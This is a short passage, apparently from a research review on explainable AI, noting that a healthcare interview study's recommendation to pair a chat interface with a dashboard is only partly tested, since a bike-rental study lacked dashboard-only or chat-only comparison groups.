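Interviewees in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* recommended combining a chat with a dashboard, and this combination has been only partly tested. The bike-rental study gave everyone a dashboard of curves and compared adding a chat with adding written answers. It had no group with only the dashboard or only the chat, so it can't show whether the two work better together than either does alone.
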